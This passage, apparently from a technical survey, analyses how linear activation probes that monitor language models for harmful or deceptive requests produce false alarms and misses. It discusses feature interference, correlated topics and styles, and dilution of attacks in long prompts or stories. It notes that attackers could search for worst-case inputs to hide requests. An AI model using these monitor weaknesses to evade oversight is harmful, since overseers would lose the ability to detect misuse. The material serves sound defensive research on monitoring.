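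Garg and colleagues also prove that the layer's width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), so no arrangement of features can do much better. In a narrower layer, some probe has overlaps larger than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates only k such features shifts the score by more than ε. The same lower bound holds for probes that only have to give a yes-or-no answer with a threshold. For these probes, the proof constructs a false alarm by finding k harmless features whose small overlaps add up to more than the threshold.

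Nonlinear methods need a width of only about k log(m/k) to recover k active features out of m. This result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing signals from few measurements. One such method finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activation. When an innocent feature overlaps with the harmful one, a linear probe always adds that overlap to the harmful feature's score. The nonlinear method can instead attribute the whole activation to the innocent feature and assign no strength to the harmful one.

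*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) applies both formulas to a million features with 100 active at a time. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear readout about 20,000, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions is wide enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one. The calculation sets the constants to 1, so the figures indicate only the scale.

The linear probe in the worked example did well with 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions because the example describes a typical combination of features, while the bound covers the worst one. In a typical combination, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so cross-talk grows with √k, and a width proportional to k keeps it constant. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign, so cross-talk grows with k and the width must grow with k² to compensate. A test on ordinary traffic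 measures the typical case, but an attacker who wants to hide a request or flood reviewers with false alarms can search for combinations closer to the worst case.

Li and colleagues analysed typical combinations for a more demanding task, in which each unit must fire only when two particular features are both active. They assumed random directions, a unit for every pair of features, and only a small fraction of features active. With the threshold midway between the scores for one and two active features, the expected number of errors vanishes at a width of about 16k log m. Moving the threshold almost up to the score for two active features reduces the required width to 4k log m. The higher threshold helps because pairs with only one active feature vastly outnumber pairs with two, so their most extreme scores fall further from the average. The threshold of a monitor for rare harm should likewise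 be well above the midpoint.

Their analysis also shows that errors cluster, because units that involve the same feature share its reading, and one inflated reading can set off many of them at once. The width at which all the units are probably correct is therefore half the width at which the expected number of errors vanishes. A company that runs several probes on the same activation can likewise expect some exchanges to set off more than one.

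The bound of Garg and colleagues applies to a full set of probes for all m features, whereas a monitor needs only a few, so the bound does not show that any particular monitor must fail. A model could store the harmful feature in a direction that hardly overlaps with those of other features. Training may also favour making important features easy to read linearly, because the next layer computes weighted sums of the activation. But if a layer is narrower than the linear bound, at least one feature has no probe that works for every combination of features, and a builder cannot tell from the width whether the harmful feature is one of those affected.

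### A trained probe can turn away from interference

A probe does not have to point along the harmful feature's own direction, although the one in the worked example did. Garg and colleagues give the example of two overlapping features, "cat" and "happy". A probe for "cat" can be at right angles to the direction of "happy" and still give a score of 1 for "cat", so it reads "cat" perfectly despite the overlap. Interference comes only from overlap between the probe and the other features.

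For the medical feature with direction a₂ and an overlap of 0.3, the corrected probe is

w = (a₁ − 0.3a₂)/(1 − 0.3²)

After the correction, w gives a score of 1 for the harmful feature and 0 for the medical one. The correction makes w about 5% longer, which increases the cross-talk from all other features by 5%, but the false alarm rate on medical exchanges falls from about 10% to 0.11%. The cross-talk increases more when the two features are closer together. With an overlap of 0.9, w becomes 2.3 times as long and the false alarm rate is still 8% after the correction, so a harmless feature this similar to the harmful one remains a problem even if the builder knows about it.

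Logistic regression can find such a correction if the training data contain enough innocent medical texts, but the difference of means does not. If medical texts are equally common in both classes, subtracting the means removes a₂ and leaves w = a₁, which still has an overlap of 0.3 with the medical feature. Features that correlate with the label in the training data cause a different problem, because training turns the probe towards them.

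In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent directions. A million features span the whole space, so some of them will always affect the probe's score. Training can reduce the effect of some features at the expense of others, but only based on those that occur in the training data. Common innocent features should occur often enough for training to reduce their effect, but rare ones may not.

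Suppose an innocent feature occurs in one of 10,000 exchanges and has an overlap of 0.6 with the probe. A random sample of 2,000 innocent exchanges has an 82% chance of not containing it. In use, with the threshold at 0.5 and 100 other active features, the monitor flags 74% of the exchanges that contain it. In a million exchanges a day, that is 74 false alarms, almost as many as the 90 real alarms in the previous section's example. A hundred such features would cause 7,400 false alarms. Each feature would probably be absent from a small test set, so it would have little effect on the results. Adding false alarms from real use to the training data can reduce the probe's overlap with these features one by one, but there may be a great many of them.

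### New combinations of familiar features

A probe can also fail when every feature appeared in the training data but some combinations did not. Barin Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic activations, where they knew the true features. In one experiment, 100 features with random directions shared 47 dimensions, and 10 were active at a time with strengths between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5. In the training data, whenever feature 1 was active, the other nine active features came from the first half of the list. In the test data, feature 1 was always active and the other nine came from the second half.

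With 1,000 or more training examples, a linear probe classified 68% of the test cases correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sparse coding instead finds a small set of active features that together explain each activation, using a dictionary of feature directions learned from the training activations. Logistic regression on the resulting feature strengths classified 88% correctly. In a separate series with up to 500 features and 5,000 training examples, the linear probe reached 83% and sparse coding 92%. With the true feature directions instead of learned ones, sparse coding reached about 97%.

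The experiment does not isolate the effect of interference. In training, feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list, so a probe could treat those features as evidence for feature 1, a shortcut that fails in the test. The classifier on the decoded strengths could have used the same shortcut but still did much better, which suggests that the overlap of features in the raw activation makes it harder for a linear probe to isolate the right one. The paper reports only accuracy, not how many errors were false alarms and how many were misses. The experiment also used random feature directions, whereas training may arrange a language model's features so that they interfere less.

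A monitor may miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar setting. A probe trained on weapons questions in plain English and on harmless computer code has examples of both features, but perhaps none of a weapons question hidden in code. The obvious precaution is to add such combinations to the training data, but their number grows much faster than the number of features.

### Sparse decoding as an alternative

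Sparse decoding should in principle let a monitor avoid most interference, but the monitor needs to know the feature directions. Barin Pacela and colleagues found that learning these directions was the main difficulty. With several thousand features, sparse coding with a learned dictionary did worse than the linear probe. At 5,000 features, the overlap between the learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary and estimate the active features in a single pass, did no better than the raw activations.

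Even a perfect dictionary can't separate inputs that produce the same activation. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, a simple nonlinear decoder identifies it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

Solving for the active features also takes a lot of computation. The method that Barin Pacela and colleagues used typically takes 100 to 300 steps. With a dictionary of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, each step takes about 8 billion multiplications if computed directly, so 100 steps take about 800 billion per token. This is more than ten times what a model with 70 billion parameters uses to process the token, while a linear probe uses 4,096 multiplications. The main advantage of activation monitors is that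 they take little computation, and they would lose it unless the method ran only on suspicious cases.

Sparse autoencoders need far fewer resources, but they have not outperformed simple probes on real models. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, in which linear probes and the difference of means both detected the concepts better than autoencoder features did. In another comparison, probes built on autoencoder features performed worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, even when training data were scarce or mislabeled.

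An autoencoder can also add a new kind of miss. In Gemma-2-2B, a learned feature for words that begin with S stayed inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for that word represented its first letter instead. A feature for weapons could similarly stay inactive when a text names a particular weapon, and a monitor that relied on the general feature alone would then miss some of the most specific requests.

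### The share of false alarms is unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured how many of a real monitor's false alarms come from interference. The theory shows that interference can cause false alarms, and the synthetic experiments suggest that it can be serious, but neither gives a figure for a monitor on a language model.

The closest evidence is a feature-by-feature breakdown of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, from *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features by their overlap with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

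They then removed features from the model's activations after instructing it to answer falsely. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's readout by 24% but changed the model's answer on just 6% of statements. Removing the same number of features that ranked high in both lists shifted the readout by only 5% but changed at least 13% of the answers. A large part of a probe's score can therefore come from features that have little influence on the model's answer. Some of this may be interference, but some of those features may be useful evidence of truth that did not affect the answer. The experiment did not examine false alarms.

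Tests of false alarms have not traced them to individual features. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on deceptive models, applied published deception probes to text without deceptive intent, such as sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and the translation of someone else's deceptive sentence. The probes often had high false alarm rates, which the paper attributes to surface cues and framing. These could affect a score through accidental overlap between features, a correlation in the training data, or both.

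To separate these causes, one could compute each feature's contribution sⱼ(w·aⱼ) to a false alarm and remove the contributions of features that are unrelated to the label in the training data. If the score then fell below the threshold, interference would have been necessary for the alarm. This test requires a trustworthy dictionary, but the one Tiwari and colleagues used left a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21, so a substantial part of each activation remained in the residual. With a strict threshold, where a small change in score decides whether there is an alarm, an error of that size could easily lead one to attribute a false alarm to the wrong cause.

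## How correlated features mislead a probe

A correlated feature can mislead a probe when it accompanies the harmful label in the training data, because training then gives it weight. If every harmful example concerns weapons and every innocent one concerns cooking or homework, a probe can separate the two classes by topic alone. Wording and style can have the same effect. Unlike interference, this fault would occur even if all features had perpendicular directions, so a wider layer would not remove it.

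### An example with two features

Suppose an activation has two entries, one for harm and one for a topic such as nerve agents. In the training data, harmful texts average 1 on both entries and innocent texts average 0. Each entry varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference of means is (1, 1), so the probe's score is the sum of the two entries. Harmful texts score 2 on average and innocent texts score 0, which puts the midpoint threshold at 1.

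A chemistry teacher's question about the treaty that banned nerve agents has harm 0 and topic 1. Questions like it have a mean score of 1, which is the threshold, so the monitor flags half of them. A probe that used only the harm entry, with a threshold of 0.5, would flag 2.3% of them. The table compares the two probes on all four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Mean harm, mean topic | Errors with harm plus topic | Errors with harm alone |
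|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, other topic | 0, 0 | 0.2% flagged | 2.3% flagged |
| Innocent, same topic | 0, 1 | 50% flagged | 2.3% flagged |
| Harmful, same topic | 1, 1 | 0.2% missed | 2.3% missed |
| Harmful, other topic | 1, 0 | 50% missed | 2.3% missed |

The training data contain only innocent texts on other topics and harmful texts on this one. A probe that combines harm and topic separates these texts better than one that uses harm alone (AUROC 0.99997 compared with 0.998), because each feature is noisy and two give more information than one. Logistic regression would also weight the two features equally, since the difference of means is the best possible direction for separating two round clusters of equal spread. A held-out test from the same source as the training data would therefore favour the probe that wrongly relies on topic.

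The topic is evidence of harmful intent, because people who want to make nerve agents usually mention them. But this evidence looks much stronger in the training data than it is, because the data contain no innocent texts on the topic. If 100 in a million exchanges on a service are harmful, and 2% of the innocent ones concern the topic, there are about 200 innocent exchanges on it for every harmful one.

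The overall false alarm rate can hide the problem too. If less than about 4% of innocent traffic concerns the topic, harm plus topic has a lower overall rate than harm alone. When the share is 2%, harm plus topic flags 1.2% of innocent texts and harm alone flags 2.3%, but four fifths of the false alarms from harm plus topic are on that one topic. Someone who asks ten innocent questions a day about nerve agents would set off five false alarms a day, compared with one every six weeks for someone who asks ten a day about other things.

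### Overt wording in collections of harmful requests

Researchers often take their harmful examples from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, or from the similar HarmBench. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in the two sets combined and found a lot of openly incriminating language, such as "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that even unskilled attackers rarely use such language. Innocent examples usually come from collections of everyday instructions, where these phrases are rare, so a probe can score very well by detecting the phrases.

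AdvBench is also repetitive. Over 45% of its requests are near-copies of another request at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If a builder splits AdvBench at random into training and test data, many test requests will have a near-copy in the training data, so the test will be a poor measure of how the probe handles new wording.

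Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes rely on such wording. They trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, each time with one harmful and one innocent dataset. The classifiers were consistently more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate on the same task, and usually above 95%. The datasets can therefore usually be separated almost perfectly without activations, although this does not prove that the probes used the same cues.

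In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these cleaned requests. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning. For probes that used Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, as the innocent class, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing of the requests caused most of the false alarms.

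Which aspect of the phrasing matters is less clear. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to "instructional patterns", the typical form of a request in these datasets. But in their cleaning prompt, they asked for replacements that sound or look like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Rephrasing changed the form of such sentences but probably also made them more natural, and the more natural wording may account for some of the improvement.

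Individual words can also mislead a probe. XSTest, a test suite for excessive caution, includes 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). The probes flagged 40–80% of these prompts.

Probes that rely on wording also miss harmful texts, such as those on another topic in the example. When the harmful training examples came from two other datasets, the probes caught at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench, and in some cases almost none. They also flagged 5–21% of the harmless instructions in Dolly, a dataset that was not in their training data.

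A more flexible classifier did not solve the problem. On Gemma-3-4B, logistic regression and a small neural network were both 99% accurate on familiar data but passed only about 23–30% of cleaned requests. Changing the layer did not help either. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, separated the familiar datasets with 94–98% accuracy and generalised just as badly as probes on later layers.

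When asked directly, the models classified at least 96% of requests correctly, and Wang and colleagues therefore believe that the models understand harmfulness. But that test used the original datasets, where counting words is nearly enough to classify the requests. It does not show that the models would have classified the cleaned requests correctly.

### Style shifts in deception probes

Style can mislead a deception probe in the same way. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions after a system prompt told them either to be honest or to give false answers, and the probes used the activation at the last token of each answer. AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four models.

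Kumar then tested the probes on text in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest model, which is no better than guessing.

More varied training data restored performance. After training on the neutral examples and four of the styles, the probes reached mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the four styles left out of training. The activations had therefore already contained a signal that a linear probe could use. The recovery also suggests that larger models are not inherently harder to monitor, and that the probe for the largest model had been trained on too narrow a range of text.

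Varying the style removes only the correlation with style. In every style, the deceptive examples still came with an instruction to answer falsely, so the improved probes may detect that instruction rather than deception. Leaving out the system prompt tokens, as Bajwa and Poesio did, does not fully solve this, because every later activation can carry information about the instruction. Also, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie.

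### Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier

The easiest way to check for these faults before deployment is to train a classifier on the text alone, using the same training and test examples as the probe. A common choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words or short strings of characters and give more weight to rare ones. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the test provides no evidence that the activations add anything. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, uses the term "redundant signal" for a probe that only repeats information visible in the prompt or output.

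Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes on four models with text classifiers. The training data came from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words with unsafe prompts that contain the same words. On types of prompt left out of training, the best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.728 and the probes had 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The weakest probe beat the text classifier there by only 0.03, so a large margin on one test set may not carry over to another.

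A probe that outperforms a word-count classifier may still be detecting a topic rather than harm, because it can recognize synonyms that were absent from the word counter's training data. A stronger baseline uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model that represent the meaning of a text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, trained all three kinds of classifier on the same 4,000 examples. They then tested them on requests reworded to make harmful ones look more innocent and innocent ones look more harmful. The table gives the median results across 15 models, with the probe applied at the last token of the user's request. The false alarm rate was each model's own rate of refusing harmless prompts, typically 4.5%.

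| Classifier | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.81 | 32% |

The probe clearly outperformed word counts but did about as well as sentence embeddings. Its one consistent advantage over the embeddings was on harmful requests presented with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. On familiar data, all of these methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96, so testing only on such data would have hidden the differences.

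The baseline can also be too weak or too strong for a fair comparison. If it isn't given all the text the model received, including the system prompt, the probe may appear better only because it had more text. The baseline can be too strong when the training and test data share distinctive keywords. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF does especially well in that case, but much worse when the test data exclude the training keywords or when both classes use similar words. Holding out keywords is therefore a useful addition, particularly for a monitor that has to catch new ways of asking for the same thing.

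### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of a harmful and an innocent text that are as similar as possible in every other respect. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to generate such pairs and reviewed each one by hand. The texts in a pair share a topic and have a similar form of request, but the action differs. For example, one concerns adapting malware for an attack and the other concerns analysing it after an attack.

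The probes were differences of means on five models, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of a separate sample from AdvBench. On AdvBench and the safe XSTest prompts, the probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 matched pairs, they caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the innocent ones. The AUROCs on these pairs show the effect of both the classifier and its training data:

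| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means on activations | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.701–0.860 |
| Logistic regression on activations | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.799–0.893 |
| Word or character counts | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.535–0.567 |
| Linear and nonlinear classifiers on activations | Other matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts, character counts or sentence embeddings | Other matched pairs | 0.908–0.955 |

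Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than the innocent one 83–93% of the time, so the difference-of-means probes detected something about the requested action. But scores differed a lot between pairs, so no single threshold worked well. Even with thresholds fitted to matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was 23–33%.

Training on matched pairs largely solved this problem, as the fourth row shows. In the two-feature example, it would give innocent and harmful texts the same mean on the topic feature, so the difference of means would become (1, 0) and the probe would use harm alone. Its false alarm rate on innocent texts about the topic would fall from 50% to 2.3%, but its rate on other innocent texts would rise from 0.2% to 2.3%. A builder therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic again after this kind of training, especially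 if only a very low rate is acceptable.

Matched pairs control only for the properties their author matched. The text classifiers in the last row did well, so the harmful and innocent requests still differed in wording. Some of that difference is legitimate, because requests for different actions need different words. Some may come from phrasing typical of the language models that wrote the pairs. A high score on matched pairs therefore needs a text-only baseline for comparison.

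A stricter test reverses the correlation between truth and following instructions. In one experiment from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic questions with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer broke the instruction by using round brackets, while the false one followed it. A probe that detects truth should still rank the true answer higher, but nearly all of the published probes they tested ranked the false one higher. Their own probe, trained partly on questions where the instruction required a false answer, ranked the true answer higher in every pair.

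Such a test can show that a probe uses a particular feature, but a probe that passes may still use others. On Gemma 4, one older probe passed this test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more correlated features to find.

### Hard negatives

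Hard negatives are innocent cases that resemble harmful ones. They are easier to collect than matched pairs because they need no harmful partner, and they test a probe where false alarms are likely. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 0–3% of ordinary instructions but 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. If 1% of a service's innocent traffic resembled those prompts, they would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the overall false alarm rate, which is far too much for a monitor for a rare harm. Kramár and colleagues also report false alarms on hard negatives separately from those on ordinary traffic.

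A low false alarm rate on one set of hard negatives does not guarantee a low rate on another. The difference-of-means probes that flagged 69–99% of the innocent requests in the matched pairs flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, so testing them only on XSTest would have missed the problem. The false alarm rate also depends on the probe and its threshold, since the probes of Wang and colleagues flagged 40–80% of the same safe prompts.

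A low false alarm rate on hard negatives also means little without a detection rate, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Schwarz found that logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers flagged at most 21% of the innocent requests in the 70 pairs, but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Adding hard negatives to the training data reduces the weight of the correlated feature. If half of the innocent training texts in the two-feature example are about nerve agents, the difference of means becomes (1, 0.5). With the threshold again at the midpoint between the class means, the false alarm rate on that topic drops from 50% to 9%, and the miss rate on harmful texts about it rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. The topic keeps some weight because nerve agents are still more common among the harmful texts.

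Training a probe on harmless requests with alarming words can also move false alarms elsewhere. Mishra and colleagues included many such requests in their training data, and their probes learned to give them low scores. With the threshold set only on alarming but harmless prompts, a linear probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the models' own refusals did at the same false alarm rate. But at this threshold, it also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model out of its safety rules. The models themselves refused only 4% of those. One such request asked about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science but wrapped the question in a fictitious system upgrade for a "privileged AI". Testing the monitor only on prompts with alarming words would have missed these false alarms.

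### Breaking down the false alarm rate

Every test so far requires the builder to guess which feature might mislead the probe. Breaking down false alarms on real traffic by topic, style and user group can reveal features that nobody thought of. The builder keeps the threshold fixed and calculates the false alarm rate for each group. AUROC within each group is not enough, because it can stay high when a topic raises all the scores in the group together. In the two-feature example, harm plus topic has an AUROC of 0.977 among texts about nerve agents, yet it flags half of the innocent ones.

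Builders should group false alarms by the people they affect. A breakdown by topic might show a high rate for malware, but only a breakdown by user would show that most of the alarms come from a few hundred security analysts whose work is interrupted every day. Builders should also measure the detection rate for each group, because a probe that relies on topic misses harmful requests on other topics. Real traffic usually contains too few known harmful cases to measure detection this way, so they have to write some for each group.

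Results for small groups are unreliable. Schwarz divided the 70 pairs into ten categories, and in four of the five models, at least one category had all seven of its innocent requests flagged. Seven flags out of seven are compatible with a true false alarm rate as low as 59%, and picking the worst of ten categories exaggerates the rate further. By the 3/n rule, showing that a group's rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 innocent cases with no false alarms, or about 60,000 cases for 20 groups.

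When a builder checks many groups, some will have high measured false alarm rates by chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% in each of 100 groups, and the builder examines 1,000 innocent cases from each. About two groups will have a measured rate of 0.4% or more. The builder should therefore confirm a suspicious rate on new cases before changing the monitor.

A confirmed difference shows where false alarms are concentrated, but not whether a correlated feature or interference causes them. Retraining the probe can help distinguish these causes. Using the difference of means on data where the topic is equally common in both classes removes the correlation but leaves any accidental overlap, as in the medical example of the previous section. A large drop in false alarms on the topic would then suggest that the correlation caused them. If the rate stays high, the cause may be interference or another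 feature that accompanies the topic and still correlates with harm, such as technical vocabulary.

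## Testing monitors for harmful requests

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting cyberattack requests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reported false alarms separately for four kinds of innocent prompt, and misses for five kinds of attack. False alarms are hard to avoid in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions, and their questions resemble ordinary programming requests. The probes' errors varied widely with how they combined the scores of individual tokens, and no method was best on every kind of prompt.

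### The test sets and the threshold rule

The innocent test prompts fall into four groups:

- ordinary short prompts, all of them coding requests;
- short hard negatives, such as questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for vulnerabilities and exercises from security courses;
- multi-turn hard negatives, which are synthetic conversations that discuss security over several turns but never become malicious;
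- long innocent prompts, which attach whole code repositories to a coding request and average more than 900,000 tokens.

The short attacks are requests of under 10,000 tokens that security experts collected and labelled. The long attacks place a harmful request before, after or inside a similarly large amount of code. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become explicitly malicious. Two more sets disguise short attacks, one by using published jailbreaks and the other by presenting the attacks as stories.

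The test split has 33,132 ordinary prompts and 812 long innocent ones. The hard negative groups appear to be much smaller, since almost all their reported rates are consistent with totals of 149 short prompts and 61 conversations.

The weighted sum that set each threshold gave a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate and 2 to the false alarm rate on hard negatives. But the validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so neither hard negatives nor long prompts affected the threshold. The weight on hard negatives counted only in the test score that ranked the probes.

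In effect, the rule minimises 50f + 5m, where f is the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and m is the miss rate on short attacks. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it catches at least ten more percentage points of short attacks for each extra percentage point of false alarms. How strict this is depends on how common attacks are. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, the rule counts one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm.

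Kramár and colleagues originally gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe they selected, the original weight gives a false alarm rate of 0.21% on ordinary prompts and a miss rate of 16.7% on short attacks. The final weight gives a false alarm rate of 0.7% and a miss rate of 8.6%. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were a short attack and the rest were ordinary, precision would be 3.8% with the original weight and 1.3% with the final one.

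### Five ways of combining token scores

Let s₁, s₂, …, sₙ be the scores of a prompt's n tokens. The mean probe averages them. The moving-average probe instead computes a running value after each token,

eⱼ = 0.5·sⱼ + 0.5·eⱼ₋₁,

and takes the largest eⱼ in the prompt as its score.

An attention probe also computes an average, but it weights token j in proportion to exp(aⱼ), where aⱼ is a second learned score. MultiMax has several "heads" that score tokens differently, and it adds up the highest token score from each head. The maximum of rolling means computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest one. These three methods first pass each activation through a small neural network, so they are not linear probes.

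The table gives the false alarm rates for innocent prompts and the miss rates for attacks.

| Prompts | Mean | Moving average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent: ordinary short | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Innocent: short hard negatives | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Innocent: multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
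| Innocent: long | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: multi-turn | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The mean probe misses nearly all long attacks because the surrounding code dilutes their scores. If 100 attack tokens each score 10 points higher than the 900,000 tokens of code around them, they raise the average by only about 0.001. Harmless early turns also dilute the scores of multi-turn attacks, but to a lesser degree.

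The attention probe can reduce dilution, but not enough for prompts this long. If it gives an attack token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 attack tokens receive 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long innocent prompts and missed 88% of long attacks, although their text says that attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts. An attention probe that they also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long innocent prompts. The method can therefore handle long prompts, but training on them took 22 times the resources.

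The moving-average probe has the opposite fault, because any short stretch of high scores can cause an alarm. A token's influence halves with each step, so the last four tokens account for 94% of the running value. A 900,000-token prompt has hundreds of times as many short stretches as the short prompts used to set the threshold. If scores were independent from one stretch to the next, a threshold that flagged 1% of 1,000-token prompts would flag 1 − 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or 99.99%, of 900,000-token prompts. The measured rate of 13.6% is far lower, probably because most code scores well below the threshold throughout.

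The moving-average probe flags three quarters of the multi-turn hard negatives, which their length alone does not explain. These conversations are full of security vocabulary, and a few tokens that resemble an attack are enough for an alarm. The training method makes this worse, because Kramár and colleagues trained the probe to give the right average over a whole prompt and switched to the maximum only when using it. An innocent conversation can have a low average, as training requires, and still contain short stretches with high scores. The mean probe, trained in the same way, flags only 8.2% of the same conversations.

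MultiMax avoids dilution because adding harmless code can't lower the maximum score. It misses only 0.4% of long attacks. It also uses the maximum during training, which pushes down the highest scores in innocent prompts. It flags far fewer hard negatives than the moving average. But longer prompts still create more chances for a false alarm, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long innocent prompts. Results for MultiMax varied widely between training runs, so the extra heads may not be the only reason for this high rate.

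The probe takes rolling means over ten-token windows, so distant code cannot dilute an attack, and a single high-scoring token is usually averaged with nine others. The attention weights can still give one token most of the weight in its window. Although the probe was trained on no long prompts, it misses 3.0% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of long innocent prompts. It is weakest on attacks with no single incriminating passage, missing 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks disguised as stories. Only 41 of the roughly 3,200 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may be part of the reason.

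### How firm the comparison is

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. To see whether luck explained the results, they repeatedly resampled the runs. Rolling means had a lower weighted test error than the mean and the moving average in every sample, and a lower error than attention and MultiMax in more than 99% of samples. They chose rolling means for further experiments partly because of these test results, so the reported errors for that design may be slightly too low.

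The hard-negative rates are much less certain than the overall ranking. The selected probe's 6.7% is 10 of 149 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 12%. MultiMax's 4.7% is 7 of 149, and the difference is too small to show which of the two is better on security questions. On the 61 multi-turn conversations, the selected probe's rate was 11.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%.

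Text classifiers also often misclassify hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same prompts and asked it to identify attacks. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, the same share as the selected probe, and flagged only 0.3% of ordinary prompts. But it flagged 14.1% of short hard negatives and 19.7% of multi-turn ones. Kramár and colleagues suspect that parts of their data are mislabeled, which may explain some of these errors.

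Training on hard negatives, which are innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, probably reduces false alarms a lot. The probes that Schwarz trained only on openly harmful requests and everyday instructions flagged at least 69% of the innocent requests in matched pairs. The Gemini training data included benign security questions, and the false alarm rate there was 6.7%. However, the two sets of innocent requests differ, so the gap between the rates does not measure the effect of hard negatives.

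### Short texts and a different ranking

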